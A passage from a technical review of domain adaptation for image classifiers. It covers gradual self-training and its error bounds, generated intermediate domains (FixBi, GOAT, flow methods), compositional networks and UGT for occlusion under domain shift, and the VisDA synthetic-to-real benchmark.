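The third and fourth rows use the same unlabelled images, but only the fourth uses their order. Order therefore accounts for about 50 points on the digits and 5 on the portraits. Extra data does not explain the result on the digits, because Kumar and colleagues gave direct self-training as many target images as gradual self-training used images in total along the whole path.

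A network can fit its own pseudo-labels without changing, so gradual self-training also needs regularisation, which discourages a network from simply fitting its training labels. When Kumar and colleagues switched off dropout (which randomly disables parts of the network) and batch normalisation, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 45.8% on the digits and from 82.6% to 76.5% on the portraits. Regularisation matters less in ordinary training as the training set grows, but here the gap stayed large even with 20,000 images per domain, with accuracy of 87.4% with regularisation and 55.1% without it.

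Keeping the probabilities as soft labels hurt accuracy similarly on the digits, where it was 44.1%. A network that gives a picture a 70% probability of being a 3 already matches the soft label "70% 3", so it learns nothing from that label.

Gradual self-training helps only when individual images change little from one domain to the next. Changing a small share of the images at each step is not enough. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues replaced the intermediate angles with mixtures of the two extremes. The first mixture had 5% steeply turned digits and 95% nearly upright ones, the next had 10% and 90%, and so on. Neighbouring domains differed in only 5% of their images, but gradual self-training reached just 33.5% accuracy, no better than going straight to the target, because each steeply turned digit was still about 55 degrees away from any digit the network could classify.

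### How errors grow with the number of steps

A chain of steps has a cost, since the wrong labels from one step become training data for the next. Kumar and colleagues proved a limit on the damage for problems with two classes:

target loss ≤ β^(T+1) × (source loss + sampling error), where β = 2 ÷ (1 − ρR)

Here T is the number of steps and ρ is the furthest any image has to move between neighbouring domains. The margin, 1/R, is the intended distance between the classifier's boundary and the images, so ρR is the size of a step as a fraction of the margin. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and between 0 and 1 for a correct prediction inside the margin. The proof assumes that some linear classifier separates the classes well in every domain, that the class proportions stay the same, and that each step is smaller than the margin.

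If each step is half the margin, β is 4. With a source loss of 1% and unlimited unlabelled images, the limit on the loss is 16% after one step, 64% after two and more than 100% after three. Tiny steps lower β only to 2, so the limit still grows exponentially with the number of steps. The growth isn't just the result of a loose proof, because Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss itself rises from 1% to at least 32% after 12 steps, however many unlabelled images there are.

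In practice, a moderately large number of steps often helps. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, therefore derived a different bound, which He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, later used to design an algorithm. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it has the form

target error ≤ source error + a × TΔ + b × T ÷ √n + c ÷ √(nT)

where n is the number of unlabelled images per domain and a, b and c are constants that the theory leaves open. Δ is the average Wasserstein distance between neighbouring domains, which is roughly the average distance that images have to move to turn one distribution into the next. TΔ is therefore the length of the whole path. The third term is the error that pseudo-labelling adds at each step, and the last term falls as the total number of images, nT, grows.

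To see the trade-off, suppose the steps divide a 60-degree turn evenly, so adding steps makes each one smaller without changing the path length. Let the source error be 2%, the path add 10 points, n be 10,000, b be 1 and c be 16.

| Steps T | Turn per step | b × T ÷ √n | c ÷ √(nT) | Limit on target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60° | 1% | 16% | 29% |
| 2 | 30° | 2% | 11.3% | 25.3% |
| 4 | 15° | 4% | 8% | 24% |
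| 9 | 6.7° | 9% | 5.3% | 26.3% |
| 16 | 3.75° | 16% | 4% | 32% |

Four steps are best here. With fewer, the classifier sees too few images, and with more, the accumulated errors of the steps outweigh the benefit of the extra images. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on rotated digits, digits with shifted pixel values, Portraits and tabular forest data. As they increased T with n fixed, the target error first fell and then rose.

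But the constants in this example are invented. If b and c are both 1, the bound is lowest at a single step, so it doesn't prove that intermediate domains help. A direct jump is also never longer than a path with stops, so adding intermediate domains can't reduce TΔ. The only benefit of extra steps in this bound is the extra data, yet pooling all that data without its order gave only 38% on the rotated digits. The bound therefore seems to miss the main advantage of small steps, which is that most pseudo-labels start out correct. The earlier analysis captures this by requiring each step to be smaller than the margin. It also gives a tighter bound when the classes are perfectly separable and images are unlimited, because a source loss of zero then stays at zero, while the later bound still grows with the length of the path.

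The later bound suggests placing intermediate domains on the shortest path between source and target, because a detour increases TΔ. That path is hard to find because Δ compares images together with their labels, and only the source has labels.

### Mixing source and target images

Many shifts come without a series of intermediate images. For example, there may be no images that fall between a collection of photographs and a collection of clip art. The simplest substitute is to blend images from the two domains.

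*FixBi* (Na, Jung and colleagues, 2020) starts with labelled source images, unlabelled target images and a model already trained with an existing adaptation method. That model supplies pseudo-labels for the target images. *FixBi* blends pairs of source and target images at two fixed ratios, 70% source with 30% target and the reverse. A source pixel of brightness 200 and a target pixel of brightness 100 become 170 in the first blend and 130 in the second. The labels mix in the same way, so a source image of a car and a target image pseudo-labelled as a bus give "70% car, 30% bus" in the first blend.

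One network trains on each kind of blend. The network for source-heavy blends gets more reliable labels, and the one for target-heavy blends sees images closer to the target. After a period of separate training, the method adds three further losses or keeps them running:

- When one network is confident about a target image, its prediction becomes a pseudo-label for the other.
- When a network is unusually unsure about a target image, training lowers the probability of the class it ranked first.
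- On equal blends of source and target, the two networks have to give similar predictions.

The method produces two trained networks and adds their class probabilities to classify a target image. Na and colleagues started with MSTN and raised its average accuracy from 65.7% to 72.7% on Office-Home and from 65.0% to 87.2% on VisDA-2017. The gain on VisDA-2017 was very uneven across classes. Accuracy on trucks was 25.7%, about the same as the source-only model's 25.9%.

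Blending accounts for only part of the improvement. On Office31, adding blending to DANN raised accuracy from 82.2% to 85.5%, and adding the three other losses raised it to 89.3%. Accuracy also depends on the blending ratio. In one transfer from online product pictures to webcam photographs, Na and colleagues drew the target's share of each blend at random from between 50% and 100%. The target-heavy network reached only 29.6%, compared with 86.0% at the fixed ratio. They attribute this to wrong pseudo-labels, which dominate the training signal when a blend is almost entirely target.

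Blended images also differ from real images that lie between the source and target. An equal blend of an upright digit and the same digit turned by 60 degrees shows two faint digits on top of each other, not one digit turned by 30 degrees. Training on such blends may still smooth the network's predictions.

### Moving features along a transport path

In their GOAT method, He and colleagues try to keep closer to the real path by blending features instead of pixels and by choosing which source image to pair with which target image. GOAT needs labelled source images, unlabelled target images and a source-trained network. It can also use real intermediate domains if they exist.

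1. Compute features for all images with the network's first layers.
2. Find the pairing of source and target features that minimises the total distance between partners. This is an optimal-transport problem.
3. Move each source feature towards its partner in equal stages. The features at each stage form one generated domain.
4. Run gradual self-training through the generated domains to the target.

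Suppose cars have a feature value of 2 by day and buses have a value of 6, while the unlabelled vehicles at night have values of 5 and 9. Pairing 2 with 5 and 6 with 9 gives a total distance of 6. Pairing 2 with 9 and 6 with 5 gives 8, so GOAT uses the first pairing. If it generated two intermediate domains, the first would have cars at 3 and buses at 7, and the second would have cars at 4 and buses at 8. GOAT produces a classifier for the target features without needing intermediate images.

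The table compares self-training through the real domains alone with the best GOAT result across settings of one to four generated domains in each gap. In this test, the digits turn by 45 degrees, and for the colour shift, He and colleagues add a constant to every pixel value. Choosing the number of generated domains by target accuracy is a form of oracle selection, although most differences between settings are small.

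| Real intermediate domains | Rotated digits: real only → GOAT | Colour-shifted digits: real only → GOAT | Portraits: real only → GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.3% → 48.5% | 40.5% → 79.1% | 73.3% → 74.2% |
| 2 | 61.6% → 70.3% | 67.6% → 90.3% | 77.0% → 79.9% |
| 4 | 75.5% → 86.4% | 77.4% → 91.8% | 82.0% → 83.6% |

GOAT works best on the colour shift, where the real change follows a straight line. On rotated digits, it fails without real intermediate domains and helps once there are two. He et al. explain that a straight line between features approximates a large rotation poorly, while real domains along the way keep the generated ones closer to the true path. On Portraits, the only dataset of real photographs in the table, four real domains add almost 9 points and generated ones add 1 to 3.

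The choice of pairing is essential. On the rotated digits, generated domains brought hardly any improvement with random or uniform pairing, while optimal transport did almost as well as pairing each digit with its own rotated copy. This test is unusually favourable, however, because the target contains the same digits as the source, whereas no source image has a true match in a real target domain.

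### Flow-based methods

A flow gradually moves features from one distribution to another by giving each point a direction and speed. Some earlier flow methods first estimated how densely target features fill each region, and a poor estimate could send samples to regions with few target images. E-SUOT, the method Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) present in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation*, avoids this estimate. It uses labelled source features and unlabelled target features to produce a sequence of networks, called transport maps, that each move the features one stage closer to the target. A classifier then trains on the moved features, stage by stage.

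Each stage has two parts. One network, w, learns to give high scores to regions that still have too few samples compared with the target. A second network, the map, then learns to move each feature x to a new position y that minimises

(distance from x to y)² ÷ 2η − w(y)

where η sets the step size. If x is 2, η is 1 and w rises by 0.5 per unit, the best position is 2.5. Training the two networks against each other is unstable, so E-SUOT adds an entropy term that lets w be trained first and the map afterwards. With adversarial training instead, accuracy on Portraits was 74.8%, compared with 86.4% for the full method.

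Chen and colleagues report these accuracies on compressed features:

| Test | Source only | Self-training | GOAT | E-SUOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 71.2% | 77.4% | 74.9% | 86.4% |
| Digits turned by 45° | 58.4% | 58.7% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| Digits turned by 60° | 36.8% | 39.9% | 37.2% | 51.0% |

The gains over the source-only model are 14 to 15 points on all three. But 51.0% on the 60-degree digits is far below the 87.9% that Kumar and colleagues reached with real intermediate angles. Although the comparison is rough because the features and networks differ, it suggests that generated domains are still a poor replacement for real ones under rotation.

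On Office-Home, E-SUOT improves accuracy less when another method has already adapted the features well. It raised accuracy from 65.7% to 71.0% with features from MSTN, but only from 72.7% to 73.4% with features from FixBi and from 73.1% to 73.5% with features from CoVi, a later method that also blends images.

*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowGDA, which requires real intermediate domains in the right order and learns a continuous movement between them. It takes the labelled source images, the ordered unlabelled domains and a source-trained network, and produces an adapted version of that network.

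FlowGDA takes a feature z in one domain and its partner z′ in the next, picks a random point on the line between them, and trains a network to predict the displacement z′ − z from that point. If z is 2 and z′ is 5, the correct prediction is 3 at every point on the line. A second network learns to move labelled source features to the current domain, and training requires the original classifier to still classify them correctly after the move. Without this requirement, accuracy fell by 2.0 points on rotated digits and 2.8 on Portraits.

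FlowGDA reached 97.0% on rotated digits, 99.2% on colour-shifted digits and 87.6% on Portraits. The best competing results that Huang and colleagues list are 90.6%, 91.8% and 84.8%. The margin on rotated digits is uncertain because the competing figures seem to come from different tests. Huang and colleagues list 83.8% for gradual self-training, which matches a result from Kumar and colleagues at up to 60 degrees, and 86.4% for GOAT, which matches He and colleagues' result at 45 degrees.

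### Wrong partners, wrong order and small tests

Optimal transport pairs features by distance, so paired features may belong to different classes. If the night-time vehicles at 5 were buses and those at 9 were cars, GOAT would still generate the same path, and the classifier would mislabel every vehicle. He and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a given feature vector has the same correct label in every domain, an assumption also used in feature matching.

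Different class proportions also cause wrong pairs, much as they do in feature matching. If buses make up half of the source but a tenth of the target, ordinary optimal transport pairs at least 40 of every 100 source vehicles with target vehicles of the wrong class. E-SUOT relaxes the requirement that the distributions match exactly, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it aligns features without using class information and may do badly under label shift.

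The order of the domains matters too. In the vehicle example, suppose the classifier adapts to the photographs with scores raised by 2.5 before those raised by 1.25. It learns to label everything a bus, and the easier photographs then can't correct it, because every new pseudo-label is also "bus". Dates or rotation angles provide an order in the standard tests, but pictures collected from the web may have none. Wang and colleagues cite a method, IDOL (Intermediate Domain Labeler), that works out an order from the images themselves. An abrupt change in the middle of a correctly ordered series can do similar damage, because errors from one failed step carry into the pseudo-labels for all later steps.

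The evidence for gradual adaptation comes mostly from small and simple tests. The rotated and colour-shifted digits are MNIST images with a single known change applied. Portraits has a real gradual shift, but only two classes and, in Kumar and colleagues' version, 18,000 photographs. The networks in these experiments usually have three or four convolutional layers, and both error bounds cover only two classes. FixBi and E-SUOT have results on Office-Home's 65 classes, but with artificial intermediate domains, so those results don't show whether a series of real ones would help. For a classifier that has to recognise cars in snow, the closest equivalent to a real series would be unlabelled photographs taken as the snow builds up, but there is no obvious equivalent for cars half hidden behind hedges.

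## Part-based generative models for shift combined with occlusion

A hedge in front of a car hides some of the features that identify the car and adds features of its own. A standard ResNet-50 averages features across the whole image before classifying them, so it gives the hedge's features the same weight as the car's. Most of the adaptation methods described so far do little about this, because the occluder and the area it hides vary from image to image. Compositional networks (CompNets) estimate which positions in the image show the object and classify it from those.

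### How a CompNet classifies an image

Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, keep an ordinary backbone but replace its head with a generative model. For each class, this model computes how probable the observed features would be if the image showed that class, and the network outputs the class that makes these features most probable. The model uses the features before they are averaged, with one feature vector for each position on a coarse grid over the image.

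The model first needs a dictionary of parts. Training scales every feature vector to length 1 and clusters the vectors from all training images. Each cluster centre μ(k) defines a von Mises-Fisher (vMF) kernel, which is roughly a bell curve for directions:

p(f | k) = exp(σ × μ(k) · f) ÷ Z

Here μ(k) · f is the cosine similarity between the feature vector f and the centre, σ sets how tightly the kernel is concentrated, and Z is a constant. Kortylewski and colleagues use σ = 30, so a vector with a similarity of 0.9 to one centre and 0.8 to another is e³ (about 20) times as probable under the first kernel. Image patches whose feature vectors are close to the same centre tend to look alike, for example the tail fins of aeroplanes or the tops of bicycle wheels. The kernels therefore act as rough part detectors, although nobody has labelled any parts.

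Spatial coefficients record where the parts occur. The coefficient α(i, k, y) is the probability of finding kernel k at position i in an image of class y. The probability of the feature vector at position i is

p(f(i) | y) = sum over k of α(i, k, y) × p(f(i) | k)

and the probability of the whole image is the product of these values over all positions. A wheel at the bottom of the picture raises the probability of "car", and a wheel at the top lowers it. Since the arrangement depends on the viewpoint, each class has four sets of coefficients, and the network uses the set that fits best.

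The last component is an outlier process for occlusion. It has its own mixture of the same kernels, q(f), fitted to pictures that contain none of the classes, and this mixture is the same at every position. At each position the network takes whichever explanation is more probable, the object or an occluder:

score(y) = sum over i of log max[(1 − z) × p(f(i) | y), z × q(f(i))]

where z is a fixed prior probability of occlusion, usually between 0.5 and 0.6. In an earlier version, the model located occluders poorly, which is why Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Localizing Occluders with Compositional Convolutional Networks*, introduced the vMF kernels.

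### A car with its middle hidden

Suppose a side view of a car has three positions, and a hedge covers the middle one. For simplicity, we assume that each feature vector matches one kernel perfectly, that a match has probability 1, and that we can ignore the other kernels. The probability of each feature is then the spatial coefficient. The source contains many buses with patterned advertisements on their sides, so a fine pattern in the middle is common for buses and rare for cars.

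| Position | Matching kernel | Car | Bus | Occluder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | Sloping bonnet | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Middle | Fine pattern (the hedge) | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Rear | Low boot | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Without the outlier process, "car" scores 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.003 and "bus" scores 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.004, so the network outputs "bus" even though "car" scores higher at both visible positions.

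With the outlier process and z = 0.5, the prior halves every factor for both classes, so it cancels out. The occluder fits the middle position better than either class does, so the network locates the occluder there and uses its 0.5 in place of both 0.01 and 0.4. "Car" now scores 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 and "bus" scores 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005, so "car" wins by 30 to 1.

The occluder model must not be too general. If it also gave bonnets and boots a probability of 0.5, both could be counted as occluders under "bus", which would then score 0.125, close to the car's 0.15. Kortylewski and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between specific and general occluder models. They chose five models, some of which fit plain surfaces and others textured ones.

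### CompNets without other shifts

Kortylewski and colleagues trained CompNets on unoccluded vehicles and tested them on occluded ones. The table compares a CompNet with an ordinary network that has the same ResNeXt backbone.

| Test images | Ordinary network | CompNet |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL3D+ vehicles, unoccluded | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| The same, with pasted objects hiding 60–80% | 55.9% | 83.3% |
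| MS-COCO vehicles with real occlusion of 60–80% | 75.3% | 87.7% |
| The same, after training both on pasted occluders | 89.0% | 91.8% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, unoccluded | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| The same, with pasted objects hiding 60–80% | 10.5% | 16.0% |

The large gain under pasted occlusion depends on the model staying generative. During training, two extra loss terms keep the kernels and spatial coefficients close to the observed features. Without these terms, accuracy averaged over all occlusion types and levels fell from 94.1% to 84.4%, close to the ordinary network's 83.4%.

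The other results are less impressive. The set with heavy real occlusion has only 73 images, so the CompNet's 12-point lead comes from nine images. After both networks train on pasted occluders, the lead shrinks to two images. On 100 ImageNet classes, many of them animals, the CompNet does slightly worse on unoccluded images, and both networks fail on most of the heavily occluded ones. The ordinary network in this test had trained on images with blanked-out patches.

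Some evidence also comes from another task, 3D pose estimation. Zhao and colleagues tested NeMo, which likewise models features generatively, on OOD-CV-v2. Under occlusion, NeMo's estimate was within 30 degrees of the true pose for 62.2% of images, compared with 41.6% for a ResNet-50. But another table in the same paper lists NeMo's score as 50.8%, so the advantage could be about 9 points or about 21.

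### Unsupervised Generative Transition

A CompNet's dictionary describes what parts look like in the source domain. If snow changes the features of a wheel, the wheel may no longer match its kernel, and the outlier process may treat it as an occluder. *A Bayesian Approach to OOD Robustness in Image Classification* (Kaushik, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2024) introduces Unsupervised Generative Transition (UGT), which updates the dictionary without target labels. UGT assumes that a new domain changes how parts look more than where they are. For example, a snowy wheel is still at the bottom of the car.

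1. **Source dictionary.** Cluster the features of the source images into 512 kernels.
2. **Transitional dictionary.** Start from the source kernels and refit them to the unlabelled target images, while pulling each one back towards its original position.
3. **Spatial coefficients.** Return to the labelled source images and learn where the transitional kernels occur for each class.
4. **Refinement.** Classify the target images, keep predictions above a high threshold such as 0.8 as pseudo-labels, and refit the spatial coefficients to them. The whole generative head can then be trained further with the generalised cross-entropy loss.

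Step 2 alternates between assigning target features to kernels, in proportion to their probability under each, and moving each kernel to

new centre = ψ × average of its target features + (1 − ψ) × source centre

where ψ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the source centre for wheels is (1, 0) and the snowy wheels assigned to it average (0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine similarity of only 0.6. With ψ = 0.5, the new centre is (0.8, 0.4), or (0.89, 0.45) after rescaling to length 1. Its similarity to both clean and snowy wheels is 0.89. The same kernel can therefore detect wheels in both domains, and whatever step 3 learns about the position of clean wheels also applies to snowy ones.

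UGT raises ψ gradually until a kernel's fit stops improving, and Kaushik and colleagues found that the starting value made little difference. They also observed that some kernels hardly need to move, such as those for vehicle windows, which look much the same when the vehicle's texture, shape or surroundings change.

Step 2 doesn't check that a kernel still represents the same part. If snow made wheels resemble the source's windows, step 2 would assign them to the window kernel, and the spatial coefficients would be wrong for the target. Feature matching can align the wrong classes in a similar way. The pull towards the source makes large moves less likely, but it can't correct a wrong initial assignment.

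### Results on OOD-CV

Kaushik and colleagues adapted models to OOD-CV's photographs with unusual context, weather, texture, pose or shape, first to all five together and then to each separately. They tested the adapted models on what they call Occluded-OOD-CV, which contains the same kinds of photographs with people, animals and other objects pasted over them. They used no occluded versions during adaptation.

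They compared UGT with an unadapted CompNet and 13 adaptation methods. These include CST, which checks pseudo-labels against the source, and MIC, which trains on partly masked images. DINE learns from a source model's predictions without access to its weights, and DUA updates normalisation statistics. The table shows the most accurate method other than UGT in each case.

| Nuisance | UGT, unoccluded | Best other | UGT, 60–80% hidden | Best other |
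|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five combined | 85.0% | 84.0% (CST) | 50.1% | 47.7% (CST) |
| Context | 87.5% | 86.7% (DINE) | 51.1% | 49.9% (MIC) |
| Weather | 85.6% | 81.7% (MIC) | 46.5% | 42.7% (MIC) |
| Texture | 93.6% | 91.8% (DUA) | 63.5% | 57.6% (MIC) |
| Pose | 89.2% | 88.7% (CST) | 48.1% | 47.1% (MCD) |
| Shape | 85.2% | 83.8% (DINE) | 56.7% | 46.7% (MIC) |

UGT leads in every row, and no competitor comes close in all of them. DINE, for instance, is within a point of UGT on unoccluded context images but more than 11 points behind when 60–80% of the object is hidden. At the two lighter levels of occlusion, only MIC beats UGT, and only on weather images with 20–40% of the object hidden, where it scores 61.2% to UGT's 60.0%.

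Many of the leads are small, however. The lightest occlusion set has 3,820 images. In a test set of that size, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so UGT's 1-point lead over CST on the unoccluded images could be due to chance. UGT also isn't much better than CST at withstanding occlusion. On the combined nuisances, UGT keeps 59% of its unoccluded accuracy under the heaviest occlusion, CST keeps 57%, and the unadapted CompNet, which starts from 72.0%, keeps 58%.

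The contrast with MIC looks much larger, since MIC falls from 83.7% to 26.2% on the combined nuisances, but the 26.2% may reflect one unsuccessful training run rather than a general weakness of the method. When adapted to each nuisance separately, MIC scores between 42.7% and 57.6% at the same level of occlusion and is second to UGT on four of the five nuisances.

UGT's smallest leads are on pose, which makes sense because a new viewpoint moves the parts, and UGT assumes that their arrangement carries over. That assumption doesn't fully explain the pattern, though. Unusual shapes should cause a similar problem, but UGT's largest lead, 10 points, is on heavily occluded images with unusual shapes.

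### Corruptions and synthetic vehicles

In a second set of experiments, Kaushik and colleagues applied ImageNet-C's corruptions at severity 4 to PASCAL3D+ photographs. The table compares UGT with the robust pseudo-labelling of Rusak and colleagues. Both methods use a VGG-16 backbone, an older convolutional network.

| Corruption | Pseudo-labelling, unoccluded | UGT, unoccluded | Pseudo-labelling, 60–80% hidden | UGT, 60–80% hidden |
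|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 87.0% | 87.0% | 34.2% | 53.5% |
| Shot noise | 88.3% | 88.3% | 34.3% | 53.2% |
| Pixelation | 94.6% | 94.3% | 34.6% | 59.1% |
| Glass blur | 80% | 81% | 31% | 37% |
| Snow | 85.4% | 88.5% | 40.8% | 52.3% |

On unoccluded images, UGT is clearly ahead only under snow, but under heavy occlusion it leads by 6 to 25 points. These results show the benefit of the generative head more clearly than the OOD-CV results do, though they compare UGT with only one type of competitor.

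The largest gains come from synthetic training images. Kaushik and colleagues took their labelled source images from UDAParts, a set of computer renderings of vehicles with random poses, textures and backgrounds. They used about 2,000 renderings per class, with real PASCAL3D+ photographs as the target and ResNet-50 backbones.

| Method | Unoccluded | 20–40% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
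| Robust pseudo-labelling | 82.2% | 43.2% | 33.5% |
| New batch-norm statistics | 95.0% | 68.4% | 35.6% |
| CompNet, unadapted | 94.0% | 65.0% | 34.7% |
| UGT | 99.2% | 95.7% | 75.3% |

An unadapted CompNet recognises 94.0% of the real vehicles when they are fully visible, so moving from renderings to photographs does little harm on its own. But the CompNet loses most of its resistance to occlusion, possibly because real parts match the synthetic kernels only loosely. Weak matches would be enough to identify a vehicle when every part is visible, but not when most of it is hidden. Updating the dictionary more than doubles accuracy at the heaviest occlusion. This comparison omits CST and MIC, so it doesn't show whether they would also have failed.

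### Which part of UGT helps

Kaushik and colleagues also measured the effect of each step. On snowy images, the unadapted CompNet scored 52.9%. The transitional dictionary and the coefficients learned with it raised this to 78.1%, and pseudo-labels raised it to 88.5%. On images with elastic distortion, the figures were 26.8%, 77.1% and 87.2%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the new dictionary, before any pseudo-labels are used, which supports the idea that the arrangement of parts carries over between domains.

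The corresponding results for OOD-CV are less reliable. One set is labelled as the combined nuisances, but its first and last scores, 69.8% and 85.2%, are those of the CompNet and UGT on unusual shapes in the main results. The scores at all three levels of occlusion also match those for shape. The combined scores should have been 72.0% and 85.0%, so the label is almost certainly wrong. A second set, labelled as texture, ends at 84.3%, whereas the main results give 93.6%.

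The scores for individual classes contain another error. The supplement to *A Bayesian Approach to OOD Robustness in Image Classification* (2024) lists an overall accuracy of 43.4% for MCC under the heaviest occlusion, but no class above 41.5%. Overall accuracy can't be higher than accuracy on the best class. These errors don't overturn the main findings, but they are a reason to give little weight to differences of a point or two.

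### Test images, pretraining and classes

UGT adapted to OOD-CV's test images without using their labels. The supplement describes fitting the dictionary for the combined nuisances with the entire OOD-CV test set as the target domain. Kaushik and colleagues excluded the subset they used for pseudo-labelling from the evaluation, and they kept the adaptation and test images separate for the corruptions and synthetic vehicles.

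Using unlabelled test images is also normal in test-time adaptation, but the 85.0% may therefore not hold for new photographs from the same domain. The occluded test images are not entirely new to the model either, because they are largely the same photographs with objects pasted over them. If the other methods adapted to the same images, this need not give UGT an advantage over them.

Differences in pretraining probably favoured UGT's competitors. UGT and the CompNet used backbones trained only on OOD-CV's source images, as did robust pseudo-labelling and the method that re-estimates batch-norm statistics. The other adaptation methods started from ImageNet pretraining, because several of them performed poorly without it. UGT's narrow lead over CST is therefore more impressive, but the comparison can't show how much UGT would improve results with a well-pretrained backbone, which is what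 most people would use in practice.

The ten classes are all vehicles or furniture, whose parts mostly keep a fixed arrangement. Chairs vary more than most, and UGT does worst on them. In the combined test, its accuracy on chairs falls from 62% without occlusion to 21% at the heaviest level, while its accuracy on sofas falls from 95% to 66%. CDAN's accuracy on chairs only falls from 67% to 66%, but this may only be because it tends to predict "chair" when little of the object is visible. Animals that can sit, stretch or curl up would presumably be harder for UGT than chairs.

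### Real occlusion and later methods

Kaushik and colleagues defend their use of pasted occluders by citing earlier studies in which pasted and real occlusion gave similar results. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) object that tests of occlusion methods have relied on artificial occluders, few classes (often only vehicles) and comparisons with outdated networks.

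They therefore built a test from videos in which objects really hide one another, with 88,000 images in 23 classes. They left out the source collection's "boat" and "vehicle" classes, which had very few unoccluded examples. Vision transformers were more accurate than convolutional networks on the occluded images and only modestly less accurate than people. The models, especially convolutional networks, still did much worse than people on objects seen through gaps in fences or leaves. Occluded-OOD-CV uses solid cut-outs, so it does not test this kind of occlusion well.

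No independent group appears to have replicated UGT. Kaushik and colleagues have extended their approach to estimating 3D pose without labels, and other researchers have developed related ideas. *Multi-Part Object Representations via Graph Structures and Co-Part Discovery* (2025) represents an object as a graph, with parts as nodes and their spatial relations as edges. It reports good results at filling in hidden parts and recognising known objects in new contexts, but it was tested on its own object-discovery benchmarks rather than on OOD-CV.

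Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, also separate the object from whatever hides it, but do so before classification. They use DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on a large and varied image collection, and test it on 196 models of car. Patches of foliage or rubble lowered its accuracy more than plain grey patches of the same size, so the occluder's texture does harm beyond hiding the car. Their method has three steps:

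1. Compare each patch of the image with patches from unoccluded reference images, one per class, and paint over the patches that match none of them in grey.
2. Estimate from the same comparison how much of the image is occluded.
3. Classify the result with a network trained on images with about that much grey.

They summarise accuracy across all levels of occlusion as the area under a curve. The full method scored 18.5 points higher than standard training on occluded images and 23.7 points higher than training on unoccluded ones. Like a CompNet, it needs no examples of the occluder. But the occluders are again pasted on, and the cars come from the same collection as the training images. In a shifted domain, a bonnet covered in snow might also match none of the reference patches, and the method would then paint over part of the car.

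## From synthetic to real images

UGT's largest gains came when the labelled source images were computer renderings. Nobody has to label an image rendered from a 3D model of a bus. The person running the renderer also chooses the viewpoint, light and background, and can produce a thousand images of buses in snow, whereas OOD-CV has very few photographs for some combinations of class and nuisance.

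In exchange, the classifier faces a new domain shift. Synthetic pictures differ from photographs in appearance, such as how surfaces reflect light. They also differ in content, since objects may have the wrong parts or stand in an empty scene, and in diversity, since the pictures may show a few object models from a few angles. Fixing one difference can leave the others in place. For example, making surfaces more realistic does not add a kind of truck that is missing from the pictures.

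### VisDA-2017

Peng, Usman and colleagues (2017), in *VisDA*, built what became the standard test of this shift. Its 12 classes are aeroplane, bicycle, bus, car, horse, knife, motorbike, person, plant, skateboard, train and truck, and it has three domains:

- The source contains 152,397 renderings of 1,907 3D models, from 20 camera angles and with four light directions.
- The validation target contains 55,388 objects cropped from MS-COCO photographs.
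- The test target contains 72,372 objects cropped from YouTube videos.

Entrants in the 2017 challenge had labels for the renderings and the COCO crops, but not for the YouTube crops, which were the final target. They could tune their methods on COCO and then adapt to the YouTube crops. The score is the average of the 12 class accuracies.

An AlexNet trained on the renderings scored 99.9% on other renderings but 28.1% on COCO, where training on real labels gave 87.3%. Matching features with MMD raised the COCO score to 51.6%, which closes about 40% of the gap to training on real labels.

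The winning entry reached 92.8% on the YouTube crops, up from 45.3% without adaptation. A similar network trained on labelled YouTube crops scored 93.4%. *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation* (2017) describes the winning method, which trains a network to match the predictions of a moving-average teacher, much as MIC does. The winning entry combined five networks. Peng and colleagues mention that some teams used the test server to choose between models, which is a form of oracle selection.

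Later papers mostly dropped the YouTube crops and adapted to COCO, as *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) did when it introduced MCD. *PCaM* (2025) lists a dataset size of 207,785, which is exactly the number of renderings plus COCO crops. Adapting to COCO leaves no separate domain for tuning. The table shows results on COCO, including several from earlier sections.

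| Method | Year | Source-only | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, with AlexNet | 2017 | 28.1% | 51.6% |
| Generate To Adapt, with ResNet-152 | 2017 | 44.5% | 77.1% |
| MCC | 2019 | 52.4% | 78.8% |
| SHOT | 2020 | 46.6% | 82.9% |
| FixBi | 2020 | – | 87.2% |
| MIC, with a vision transformer | 2022 | – | 92.8% |

The networks improved along with the adaptation methods. In *Generate To Adapt* (2017), replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-152 raised adapted accuracy from 63.1% to 77.1% with the same method. MIC's score is above the 87.3% of the AlexNet trained on real labels, but a vision transformer trained on those labels would presumably also outperform AlexNet.

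Peng and colleagues also made the COCO crops easier to classify by leaving out any less than 70 pixels wide or high. When they put these back, the accuracy of an adapted 152-layer network fell from 64.5% to 47.7%.

### The real photographs behind the results

All the challenge entrants started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which contains labelled photographs of buses, trucks and aeroplanes. The rules forbade linking ImageNet's classes directly to VisDA's, but the pretrained features could already separate real vehicles before training on renderings began. Peng and colleagues write that this pretraining made the problem "considerably easier". They urged researchers to work without it because fields such as medical imaging have no equivalent of ImageNet, and said that doing so would be "a substantial challenge" for existing methods.

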